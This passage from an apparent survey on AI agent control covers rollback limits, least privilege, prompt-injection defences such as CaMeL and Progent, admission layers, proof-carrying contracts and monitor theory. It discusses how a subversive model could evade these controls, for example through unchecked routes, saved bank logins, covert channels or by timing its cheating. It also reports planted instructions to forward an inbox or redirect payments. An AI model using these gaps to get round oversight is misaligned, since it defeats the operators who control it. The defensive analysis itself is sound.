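Even when an action can be compensated, the compensation may fail. The hotel's cancellation deadline may have passed, or its website may be down. When Mohammadi and colleagues simulated this by making 30% of compensations fail at random, 43 of 600 transactions left some effect in place. Atomix correctly reported each of these, so an operator could deal with them by hand. In a separate run with that reporting switched off, 36 of 600 transactions appeared clean when they were not. Compensation is least reliable when it depends on someone with a reason to refuse, such as the stranger who has received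 the firm's $4,800.

The gate has a related weakness when a task includes two irreversible effects, because Atomix releases them one after the other. If it sends an email saying the firm has paid and the bank then rejects the payment, it cannot take the email back. It can retry the payment and report what went wrong, but preventing the problem would require the mail service and the bank to coordinate their commits, which ordinary services do not do.

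A deeper problem is that something has to trigger the rollback. Software can respond to a crash, a timeout or a rental company without cars because each produces an error, but the database records a fraudulent payment as a successful transaction. Somebody still has to examine the payment and recognise that it is wrong, so the firm has only postponed the review. Meanwhile, other people may rely on the result. An altered price that stays in the spreadsheet for a month can end up in dozens of quotes and invoices, each of which then needs its own correction.

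This changes the calculation at the start of the section. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is bad, but that each action is a $4,800 payment the firm cannot recover. Acting first then costs an average of $4.80 per payment. If an employee's time costs the firm $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs 50 cents. A reviewer who caught only a quarter of the bad payments would save an average of $1.20 per payment, more than twice the cost of the check. If the model is subversive, the firm cannot count on a rate of one bad payment in 1,000, because the model controls how often it cheats and can favour the effects that are hardest to undo.

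Rollback is also uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27, while 269 deal with retrieving such records and 200 with writing them. The search deliberately included work on rollback, so the low number is unlikely to be an oversight.

The exact figure of 27 is less certain. When two people independently classified a sample, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had counted as offering rollback. The total also combines three different abilities: correcting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. Undoing external effects is the rarest of these, and a strategy of acting first depends on it most. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds, or what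 resources it takes, once an agent's records have been corrupted.

Even designs for undoing agents' actions hold the irreversible ones. Cordon keeps them in an outbox, Atomix puts them behind a gate, and Wang and Zheng propose storing them until a branch commits. Undo can reduce the number of actions that need holding. An operator could let an agent use restorable and compensable tools fairly freely, as long as someone would notice mistakes in time. But only about a quarter of the tools that change anything are restorable or compensable, according to Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels. The operator would have to hold the effects of the rest or keep those tools away from the agent.

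## The case for limiting in advance what agents can reach

An agent that has no way to send money needs no reviewer to stop it from doing so. Suppose the firm wants a weekly list of invoices due. It gives an agent permission to read the one mailbox where invoices arrive, but no tool for sending mail, no bank login and no web browser. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but it has no way to forward anything.

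The same limit works against a subversive model, which cannot get around it by waiting until reviewers are busy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that software which detects 99% of planted instructions still fails as security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% it misses. If the agent really lacks a permission, an attacker cannot trick it into using that permission. Limiting permissions in advance also doesn't delay harmless actions.

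### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

The same paper recommends refusing access by default and listing what is allowed. If the operator leaves a legitimate action off that list, the request fails and somebody complains, whereas a harmful action missing from a list of forbidden ones succeeds, perhaps without anybody noticing.

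One way to grant narrow access is to give the agent a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that entitles whoever presents it to use a particular object. The mailbox agent would have only a ticket to read the invoice mailbox. The more common arrangement is an access control list, which records who may use each object. An agent that logs in under an employee's name gets access to every object whose list includes that employee.

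Another way is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where programs can reach only the files and network addresses the operator has opened to them. This suits agents with a shell, because the limits also apply to any program the agent writes. But sandboxes are often coarse. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a misled agent can still mail out confidential data if its sandbox permits outgoing mail. The mailbox agent therefore needs a read-only login as well as a sandbox.

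### CaMeL and the fixed program

Permanent limits suit the mailbox agent because its job never changes. Most agents do many jobs, so some designs set new limits for each task. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the program of actions before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written.

It divides the work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The first, the planner, sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second reads emails and other untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return a piece of information, such as an address, in the format the program expects. Conventional software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.

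Willison gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program fetches the email, has the second model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the inbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for that. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), outside text may affect which of a program's branches the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a new one.

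The email can still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and anything derived from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policy. Bob's address came from an email, so it is untrusted, and the policy might allow reminders only to known addresses. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message before sending it, which is a form of prior review.

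These protections assume an honest planner. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that an attacker can alter what appears on the screen but not the planner. A subversive planner could write a harmful step into the program. CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, treats values that the planner writes into the program as trusted, so an accomplice's address would pass a check that looked only at where the address came from. To catch it, the policy would have to compare the address with a list of known addresses.

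Someone can inspect all of a fixed program before it runs, which is one advantage against a subversive planner. CaMeLoT automates part of this inspection. It works out the paths the program could take and checks whether any breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network without the security team's approval. If one does, the planner has to revise the program before the interpreter calls any tool.

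### Progent and the changing policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent decide what to do as it goes, but checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request. Conventional software then enforces them and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read recent mail and post messages. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts to that name only. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt and tells the agent to continue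 with its task.

The model that proposes these updates has read untrusted text, so it may itself be misled. Progent therefore compares the current rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, Progent applies the update automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones blocked. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tools is an expansion, and restricting posts to one name is not. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests were expansions.

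These approvals are few, but each covers more than the approval of a single action would. Someone who approves a rule for posting on Slack has to accept messages that the agent has not yet written, whereas someone who reviews a held message can read it first.

### How the two designs compare

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, tested both designs against their own system, which can hold doubtful effects. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which the agent encounters a planted instruction. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

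| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

CaMeL stopped all but about one of the 629 attacks (0.2%), but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as without a defence. Progent reduced ordinary task completion by only 4.5 percentage points but let about 72 attacks through. The pattern was similar with Qwen3.6-35B, a model with publicly available weights. The agent completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, 82.1% with Progent and 87.0% with no defence.

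The set-up put CaMeL at a disadvantage because nobody was available to approve anything, so a call that it might have referred to the user failed. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on the same benchmark. Progent has also done better elsewhere. With GPT-4o as the agent, Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the model and on whether anyone can grant exceptions.

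Attack success is also an incomplete measure for a subversive model, because it counts only the harmful calls that an agent made. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what a defence would have allowed. At various points in each task, its software presents the defence with calls that the task doesn't need, each weighted by potential harm, from 1 for a needless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Leakage is the share of this total weight that the defence allows. If a defence blocks nine needless reads but allows one irreversible payment to a stranger, it has blocked 90% of the calls, but its leakage is 27 / (9 + 27), or 75%.

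Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including CaMeL and Progent, and found that leakage varied widely and could not be predicted from attack success or task completion. Two defences with almost identical leakage differed by 37 percentage points in task completion. Leakage is the more relevant figure for a subversive model, which can propose any call the defence would allow, whether or not a benchmark includes it.

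### Useful agents need broad access

The mailbox agent is safe largely because it does so little. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a more typical case, a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task might require changing code to repair a failing build, and the one after that might involve another repository.

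Operators can either grant broad access at the start or approve extensions as the work proceeds. Agents may choose a tool with more privileges than the job needs. In tests that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents did this in over 30% of cases.

Limits set in advance work worst when the agent has to discover what the job involves. The AgentDyn benchmark tests this with 60 open-ended tasks. GPT-4o completed 6.7% of them with Progent and 53.3% with no defence, according to published results that Hempel and colleagues reproduce. They left CaMeL out because it fixes its program before the task begins. CaMeL would have the same trouble with the emailed to-do list, since its planner never sees the email that contains the steps.

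Foerster and colleagues tried to get around this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner writes a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. These programs had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and the strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

Parkinson and colleagues propose flexible limits instead. An agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a short time, at a price that its planner can see. Certain combinations remain forbidden. For example, one session may not combine untrusted text, sensitive data and the power to change or send things outside. If φ is the share of these three properties that the session already has, the price of further permissions is multiplied by

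1 / (1 − φ),

which is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The system refuses the third outright. Giving up a permission doesn't reset the count, because the agent may remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal, and the invoice agent illustrates a difficulty with it. That agent reads suppliers' documents, sees bank details and makes payments, so its job requires all three. The operator would have to divide the work or give someone else the final decision.

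### The confused deputy

Even well-chosen permissions can allow harm. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler permission to write to the directory the compiler was stored in, so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the billing records.

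Each permission had a legitimate purpose, but the compiler acted for both Tymshare and the user, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which work like tickets. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the output. A user without access to the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler.

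Agents are prone to the same confusion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the number of parties involved, since one requests the task, another chooses the action and a third may hold the login. Sharma and colleagues give an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent. The agent has to change a standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200, but it also encounters a planted instruction to redirect a different standing payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that only names permitted tools must allow both or neither.

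The operator could solve that problem with a narrower permission that lets the agent change only the amount of the rent payment. But the new amount comes from the notice, and the permission cannot establish whether the landlord is entitled to the increase. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop harm that stays within the privileges a task needs, such as a seller manipulating an agent into choosing its product from several valid options. A subversive model can cause such harm without being misled. If it may pay registered suppliers, it can pay one for goods that never arrived.

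### Fewer actions to review

Limits can still save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 requests a day, of which 900 read permitted records, 60 edit a private copy of the spreadsheet and 40 are payments. One rule refuses the five payments to accounts outside the supplier directory. Another releases payments under $200 that match an order, up to a total of $1,000 a day, which covers 20 more. A person then reviews the remaining 15, which takes an hour at four minutes each, compared with two hours and 40 minutes for all 40.

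Because the daily total is capped, a subversive model that splits a theft into small payments can take at most $1,000 a day without review. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main gaps in current systems.

Even the mailbox agent's work needs some checking. If its weekly list gives a wrong account number, an employee may pay the wrong person, although the agent never interacted with the bank. Progent would not catch this either, because it checks tool calls, not the text an agent writes.

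Unlike review, removing a permission also reduces what the whole system can do. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of how agent products divide authority, found that adding a model reviewer to Google's Gemini agent divided control over what the system could do without changing what it could do. An operator who still needs payments must leave some part of the system able to make them, but can require a reviewer's agreement first.

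Saltzer and Schroeder's paper gives an example that combines limited access with review. An airline might withhold its passenger lists from reservation clerks so that a police request for one goes to the right manager. Similarly, a firm can take away an agent's bank login and let it pay suppliers only through the admission layer.

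## Can every action be made to pass through the layer?

Taking away the agent's bank login helps only if the agent has no other way to pay. For example, the firm may have left a password saved in a browser on the same computer. The admission layer can hold only the effects it receives, so even a perfect reviewer cannot stop a payment sent through that browser.

Complete mediation, in which every effect passes through the admission layer, would prevent this. But it is a property of the whole system, so an operator could read all of the layer's code, find no mistakes, and still not know about the browser.

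An agent can also cause effects indirectly, through other programs. Suppose a script pays every invoice marked as approved in a spreadsheet. If the agent marks an invoice as approved, the layer may release the edit as a harmless file change, and the script then sends the money. The operator therefore has to find out which other programs act on anything the agent can change.

### Counting the routes

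One way to check coverage is to list every route from the agent to the rest of the system and test each one. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, did this for Anima OS, an experimental operating system that runs agents in a sandbox. Its kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, checks their tool calls. The list has 59 routes:

| Kind of route | Total | Checked | No check needed | Check missing |
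|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the sandbox offers to agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls, which are requests from programs to the kernel | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All routes | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Ten routes need no check because they only read descriptive information or touch nothing the system protects. Of the other 49 routes, 43 (about 88%) have a check. The remaining six can reach stored data, outside content or messages, and Son plans to add checks to them. Son claimed complete coverage of 123 routes in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test.

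The 88% is a fair measure of progress but a poor measure of protection against a subversive model, which could use one of the six unchecked routes every time. The list of routes may also be incomplete, and testing the routes on it would not reveal any that are missing. It covers the documented ways for an agent to call the system, but not routes that depend on bugs in the sandbox software or exploitable flaws in the kernel.

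Even a complete list would only ensure that a person or system decides on each action, not that the decision is correct. In a separate test, Son's system checked all 101 tool calls but decided wrongly on 16, letting through 7 of 37 dangerous calls and blocking 9 of 64 harmless ones.

### Three places for the layer

An operator can put the layer inside the agent's own program, at the tool call, or at the boundary of the machine. The choice affects what information the layer can use to decide and what happens when the operator overlooks something.

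A check inside the agent's own program, which runs the tools the model requests, has the most context, including the conversation and the agent's progress through the task. *Metis* (2026) takes this approach for software-engineering agents. Its runtime decides whether to permit a call before it has any effect, but the paper does not claim that the runtime isolates the programs involved from each other.

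Such a check is only as secure as the program around it. Son objects that a safety library running in the agent's process has the same privileges as the agent, so other code in that process can skip or change it. A model that only produces text cannot do this by itself, but one with a shell might be able to if its commands run with the same privileges. Ordinary design faults matter too. *Stop Means Stop* found frameworks in which an approval request paused one branch of the agent's work while an action in another branch went ahead. If a programmer adds a tool but forgets to add the check, the tool runs without it.

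A layer placed at the tool call receives the tool's name and arguments before the tool runs. For a payment, these include the amount and the account, which is much of what a reviewer needs. The layer can be a separate program, as in the repair *Stop Means Stop* proposes, where a wrapper around each tool submits the proposed effect to an outside gate and performs it only after the gate releases it. The agent's framework may still run its branches in the wrong order, but this can no longer cause a wrapped payment to be sent early.

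The layer depends on knowing what each tool does. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that tools do not declare their side effects, so the platform has to work out which calls are reversible. A shell is particularly hard to check because one command can start a program that performs thousands of actions. As Hempel and colleagues note, monitors at this level see only the actions an agent declares. A tool without a wrapper also runs unchecked. The operator can reduce this risk by, for example, giving the bank login only to the layer, so that a payment tool that was never wrapped cannot log in.

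A layer at the boundary of the machine checks what programs try to do. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them and sends network requests through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. If an agent runs a software test that also tries to upload a password file, the tool call might contain only "run tests". The upload still has to use the network, so AgentBouncer can block it there and let the tests continue.

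Checking actions at the level of system calls covers more of them but reveals less about what they mean. A system call may show that a program is sending encrypted data to a bank, but not that the data is an order to pay $4,800. AgentBouncer partly makes up for this by giving the model that decides on each request a description of the task and the tool call. The layer also has to rely on the operating system and the sandbox, and it can't cover tools that run elsewhere, such as the web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers.

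| Place | Information available | What the layer relies on | If the operator overlooks a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | The conversation, the task so far and each request | The agent's program and any code with the same privileges | The action goes through |
| At the tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Correct knowledge of what each tool does | The action goes through, unless only the layer has the necessary login |
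| At the machine's boundary | Files, programs and network connections | The operating system and the sandbox | The action fails, if the boundary blocks by default |

The last column gives a strong reason to choose the boundary. If the operator forgets a legitimate route there, somebody notices, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing access by default. In either of the other two places, everything appears to work despite the omission.

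The operator can combine the boundary with a check at the tool call. The boundary blocks all outgoing connections except the one to the admission layer. The layer holds the bank login and presents each payment to a reviewer in terms a person can understand. *Stop Means Stop* describes two ways to use the operating system's kernel to enforce this boundary for network traffic. Files and system calls need their own restrictions, which the gate cannot supply. If a channel has no such restriction and the operator doesn't block it by default, it still depends on programmers remembering to use the gate.

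### An experiment with two placements

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compares a check in the agent's control flow with one at the tool call. The agents handled customer-service tasks for a simulated bank and had to verify the customer's identity before any write, meaning a tool call that changes something, such as submitting a transaction.

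All three versions of the agent used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and received the bank documents they needed. The first had no check and relied on its prompt. In the second, a program divided the work into phases, such as verification and execution, and sent the agent back to verification if it reached execution too early. In the third, software intercepted any write that came before a successful verification and told the agent to verify the customer first.

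| Check | Tasks evaluated | Tasks with a write before verification | Share of tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| In the agent's control flow | 90 | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| At the tool call | 96 | 0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

With the check at the tool call, none of the agent's 467 writes ran before verification. Without a check, 1.4% of writes did, in 4.3% of the tasks.

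The check in the control flow failed because the program had to infer which phase the agent was in. When it inferred the wrong phase, a write could go through before verification. The check did help some models, reducing the share of tasks with an early write from 41.7% to 11.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and a less reliable way of finding documents, that share rose from 2.1% to 9.5%. Each phase also restricted which tools the agent could use, which probably contributed to the fall in completed tasks.

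The zero is expected, since the software blocks every early write. The more useful finding is that blocking them did not stop the agent from doing its job. The share of tasks completed rose slightly, from 0.462 to 0.490, but this is probably noise, since each agent attempted each task once and a repeat of some DeepSeek-v4-Pro runs differed by about three tasks. Each task cost about two and a half times as much, partly because the agent sometimes needed extra steps to verify the customer.

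This was a fairly easy test. Only four of the 93 tasks without a check involved an early write. Lim and colleagues report the tool-call check only for this model, and Haiku, at 41.7%, would have been a harder test. No agent was trying to get around the rule, and every write in the simulated bank was a tool call, so the check could cover them all. The agent itself also called the tool that recorded a successful verification, so against a subversive model the check would depend on how well that tool tested the customer's identity.

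### Safety against any agent

If the agent can act only through a gate, and the gate admits only actions that keep certain rules, then those rules hold whatever the agent's goals are. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) formalizes this idea as a theorem. The approach is attractive in practice because nobody has to verify the agent.

They call their gate the Airlock. The parties first write a contract in a formal language, stating what must remain true while the agent works. The agent must then attach to every tool call a proof that the call will keep the contract. Finding a proof can be difficult, but that is left to the agent, and a small trusted program can easily check the result.

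In the paper's main example, a travel agent may spend at most €2,000 and send the client's passport only to the consulate. An email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the agent tries to do so. The agent cannot prove that this recipient is allowed, so the Airlock refuses the call. This check does not depend on detecting the attack or knowing why the agent made the request.

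To see why the rules hold, let *s* be the current state of the records and let C(*s*) mean that this state satisfies the contract. For a tool call with input *i*, let D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that the records could be in state *s*′ at some point during the call. Leaving aside changes that happen while the proof is being prepared, the agent must prove that

if C(*s*) and D(*i*, *s*, *s*′), then C(*s*′)

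for every possible *s*′, and for every *s* that fits what the agent can see. It must also show that D allows at least one outcome, because otherwise the statement would be true for the empty reason that there is nothing to check.

The contract starts in a state that satisfies C. Each admitted call preserves C, and so does the Airlock's own routine, which runs between calls. By induction, C holds for as long as the contract runs, regardless of how the agent chooses its calls.

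For a payment budget, the condition is that the new payment plus the amount already reserved must not exceed the budget. Suppose the invoice agent has a budget of $10,000 and the Airlock has already reserved $6,000 for earlier payments. A payment of $3,500 would bring the total to $9,500, so a proof exists. A payment of $4,800 would bring it to $10,800, so no valid proof exists and the payment cannot go out. The Airlock records each reservation before it contacts the payment provider, so payments still in progress count against the budget.

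Now suppose the agent also has a browser that is logged in to the bank, and uses it to pay $5,000 directly. The argument then breaks down in one of three ways:

- The Airlock's records do not show the payment, so they no longer describe the firm's real spending.
- The records show the payment, but the model D of whichever tool was running had ruled out such a change, so D was wrong.
- D allows for direct payments by the agent at any time. Every tool call could then coincide with a breach of the budget, so no call has a valid proof and the Airlock refuses them all.

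This is why the theorem needs isolation as well as a gate. Ciliberto and colleagues compare a tool running alongside an agent α with the same tool running while no agent is active. Let E(α) be the set of outcomes possible in the first case and E(0) the set possible in the second. If the agent is isolated, then

E(α) ⊆ E(0),

meaning that the agent's presence adds no new outcomes. An engineer can therefore study the payment tool once, without any agent, and apply the conclusions to every agent that later uses it. The paper comes with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

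An agent does not have to be isolated from every service. It could keep direct access to a service if the tool models covered everything it might do there and none of those actions could break the contract.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem rests on seven assumptions, none of them about the agent's motives:

1. *Sound checking*: the checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. *Coverage*: the model of each tool includes every state that can occur while the tool runs.
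3. *Initialisation and control*: the contract starts in a state that satisfies its rules, and the Airlock's own routine keeps it there.
4. *Execution integrity*: the Airlock runs as designed, and the call it performs is the one it checked.
5. *Fidelity*: the records continue to describe the world correctly.
6. *Adequacy*: keeping the contract gives the parties the protection they wanted.
7. *Isolation*: the agent affects the system only through calls that the Airlock performs.

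Sound checking is probably the safest of these assumptions, because proof checkers can be small and the parties can run a second, independent one. The assumptions about the Airlock's software are harder to establish, but they concern a fixed program that engineers can inspect and test. The parties can also confirm remotely that the Airlock is running the inspected version.

Coverage and fidelity depend partly on how outside parties behave. If the payment provider lets merchants exceed a payment limit by 5%, the $3,500 payment could cost $3,675. The Airlock would have to reserve the larger amount, but testing its own code would not reveal this. A hotel can also send a genuine confirmation and later cancel the booking. The operator needs evidence about how the provider and the hotel behave, or a promise from them to cover the loss.

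Adequacy is the most doubtful assumption for the invoice agent. A budget does not stop a $3,500 payment to the wrong account. Limiting payments to accounts in the supplier directory would stop that one, but would still allow payment for goods that never arrived. The contract can require an appointed expert, such as a person or a model, to give a verdict on whether the goods arrived. The theorem then guarantees that no payment goes out without a favourable verdict, but the verdict may be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a formal contract may not express what its parties intended.

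There is also no evidence yet of how well the system works in practice. The paper leaves to later research whether agents can find proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. An agent that cannot find a proof remains safe, but it cannot complete its task, such as paying an invoice.

Part of this argument still applies when the gate relies on human reviewers. Isolation and complete mediation ensure that the agent causes only the effects the reviewers release. The safety of those effects then depends on the reviewers' decisions, which no proof supports.

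### How far isolation can go

The usual way to isolate an agent is to run it in a sandbox with no network connection. If its model runs on another company's servers, the sandbox has to allow a connection to that company, which then receives everything the agent sends it, including any bank details.

Anderson's warning about failed break-ins also applies to sandboxes. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents under evaluation had reached outside systems the previous month.

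In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to prevent a program from leaking the information it works with. He pointed out that programs can convey information through channels that nobody designed for communication. Engineers can reduce such leaks, but it is very hard to show that none remain. Son explicitly leaves these leaks out of scope, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* assumes, without proof, that isolation prevents them.

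This problem affects secrets more than payments. The bank has to accept an order before the firm's money moves, so the operator can concentrate on controlling the few logins that can place one. But a customer list can leak through any channel that reaches someone who can read it. An operator can therefore be more confident in prior review of payments than of disclosures, and has good reason to withhold information the agent doesn't need for its job.

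## Can actions be held while the agent keeps working?

Suppose the invoice agent asks at nine in the morning to pay $4,800, and the reviewer opens the request at ten. If the agent waits, it loses an hour it could have spent reading the day's mail and matching other invoices to their orders. With 15 payments a day to review, it could be idle most of the time. The admission layer could instead hold the payment and let the agent continue its other work.

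Letting the agent keep working while an action is held gives the reviewer more evidence, because the agent's next steps may show whether the action was harmless. But the agent doesn't know whether the action will be approved. If it emails a supplier to say that a held payment is on its way and the reviewer then refuses the payment, the firm has sent a false statement. The admission layer therefore has to track everything that depends on an effect it is holding.

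### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop the program it watches. The monitor checks each step just before the program takes it, and either allows the step or terminates the program. It makes this decision using only that step and the ones before it, without information about later steps.

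One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If the program tries to send a message after reading one, the monitor terminates the program.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property. Once a program has broken it, nothing the program does later can repair the violation. To put this more exactly, let P be the set of acceptable runs of a program, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some i for which

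no continuation of σ[..i] belongs to P.

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only allow or halt execution can enforce only safety properties. Many useful rules are safety properties, such as a spending cap, a ban on certain recipients, or a requirement to verify a customer's identity before changing their account.

Now suppose the firm's rule is that payment must follow every order. If the run ended right after an order, it would break the rule, but while the run continues the agent can still comply by paying. The monitor must decide whether to allow the order without knowing whether the agent will pay. If it allows the order, the agent may crash or never pay. If it halts the agent, it may stop one that was about to pay.

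Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide the service, because the seller can stop acting.

Deadlines cause a different problem. A rule that the firm must pay suppliers within 30 days is a safety property, since the firm breaks it at a definite moment. But halting the agent on day 29 does not prevent the violation, because the monitor cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about limits on how long a program may wait for a resource. Holding a payment can make it late, so an operator needs a rule for held effects that are close to a deadline.

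### Edit automata

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, gave the monitor two further powers. It can suppress an action, which keeps the action from happening without stopping the program, and it can insert an action of its own. They call a monitor with both powers an edit automaton. It can deal with the order like this:

| The agent's request | The monitor's response | What has gone out |
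|---|---|---|
| Order 10 boxes | Suppresses the order and remembers it | Nothing |
| Pay for 10 boxes | Inserts the order, then releases the payment | The order and the payment |

If the agent stops after the first request, the supplier never receives an order. In Bauer and colleagues' own example, customers at a market take apples and pay for them. If a customer takes apples and then does anything other than pay for the same number, the monitor issues a warning and abandons the sale.

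A monitor that interferes this much needs some standard of good behaviour. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, use two requirements. If σ is the sequence of actions the program requests and τ is the sequence the monitor lets out, then:

- *Soundness* means that τ always obeys the rule.
- *Transparency* means that if σ already obeys the rule, τ is equivalent to σ.

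A monitor that suppresses every action is sound for the order rule, because a firm owes nothing if it places no orders, but it is not transparent. One that releases every action is transparent but not sound. The operator can define "equivalent" as the same actions in the same order, or choose a looser definition that ignores unimportant differences.

Neither requirement limits how long the monitor may take, and this lets it enforce more rules. In their 2002 paper, Bauer and colleagues required the monitor to pass on each acceptable action immediately. Under that requirement, an edit automaton watching an unrestricted program could enforce only safety properties, despite its extra powers. A monitor that may release acceptable actions late can also enforce the order rule.

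There are still limits. The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it has infinitely many acceptable beginnings. In practice, this means that the work must keep reaching a point where everything so far is in order. An agent that always pays for one order before placing the next reaches such a point after every payment. But suppose its orders overlap:

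order 1, order 2, pay 1, order 3, pay 2, order 4, pay 3, …

The agent eventually pays for every order, but from the first order onwards at least one is always unpaid. A monitor that holds actions until every order is paid for will therefore never release anything. It could release each order together with its payment, but this changes the sequence of actions, so the monitor is transparent only if the sequence does not matter.

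Suppression also requires the monitor to simulate the action's result, which is impossible if the agent needs a real answer. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot hold back an email and still let the program read the reply to it. The order rule can fail in the same way. If the payment must include an order number issued by the supplier, the agent cannot pay until the order goes out, but the monitor is holding the order until the agent pays.

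A late action may also have a different result, for example if the supplier has raised its prices since the agent placed the order. And the monitor cannot insert some actions, such as signing a document with a key it does not have.

### Results for tool-using agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to a gate that must allow, block or replace each of an agent's actions before it commits, and must pass on every acceptable action as soon as the agent proposes it. Apart from the trivial rule that forbids everything, such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can track. For example, it could cap the total that an agent transfers to each recipient in a day, or stop all messages after a user withdraws the agent's access. It cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, which an edit automaton can enforce by holding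 the payment until the agent asks to send the confirmation.

Allowing the gate to replace one action with another does not let it enforce any additional rules. An operator who wants to enforce rules like the one about confirmations therefore needs a layer that can hold actions.

These results assume that the gate receives correct facts. For example, the theorem covers a rule against emailing personal data to strangers only if the judgement of what counts as personal data is always right. The rules should also be simple enough to analyse. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, no program can work out for every rule whether it would ever block anything. Ray shows that ordinary caps and quotas avoid this problem because their counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed limits.

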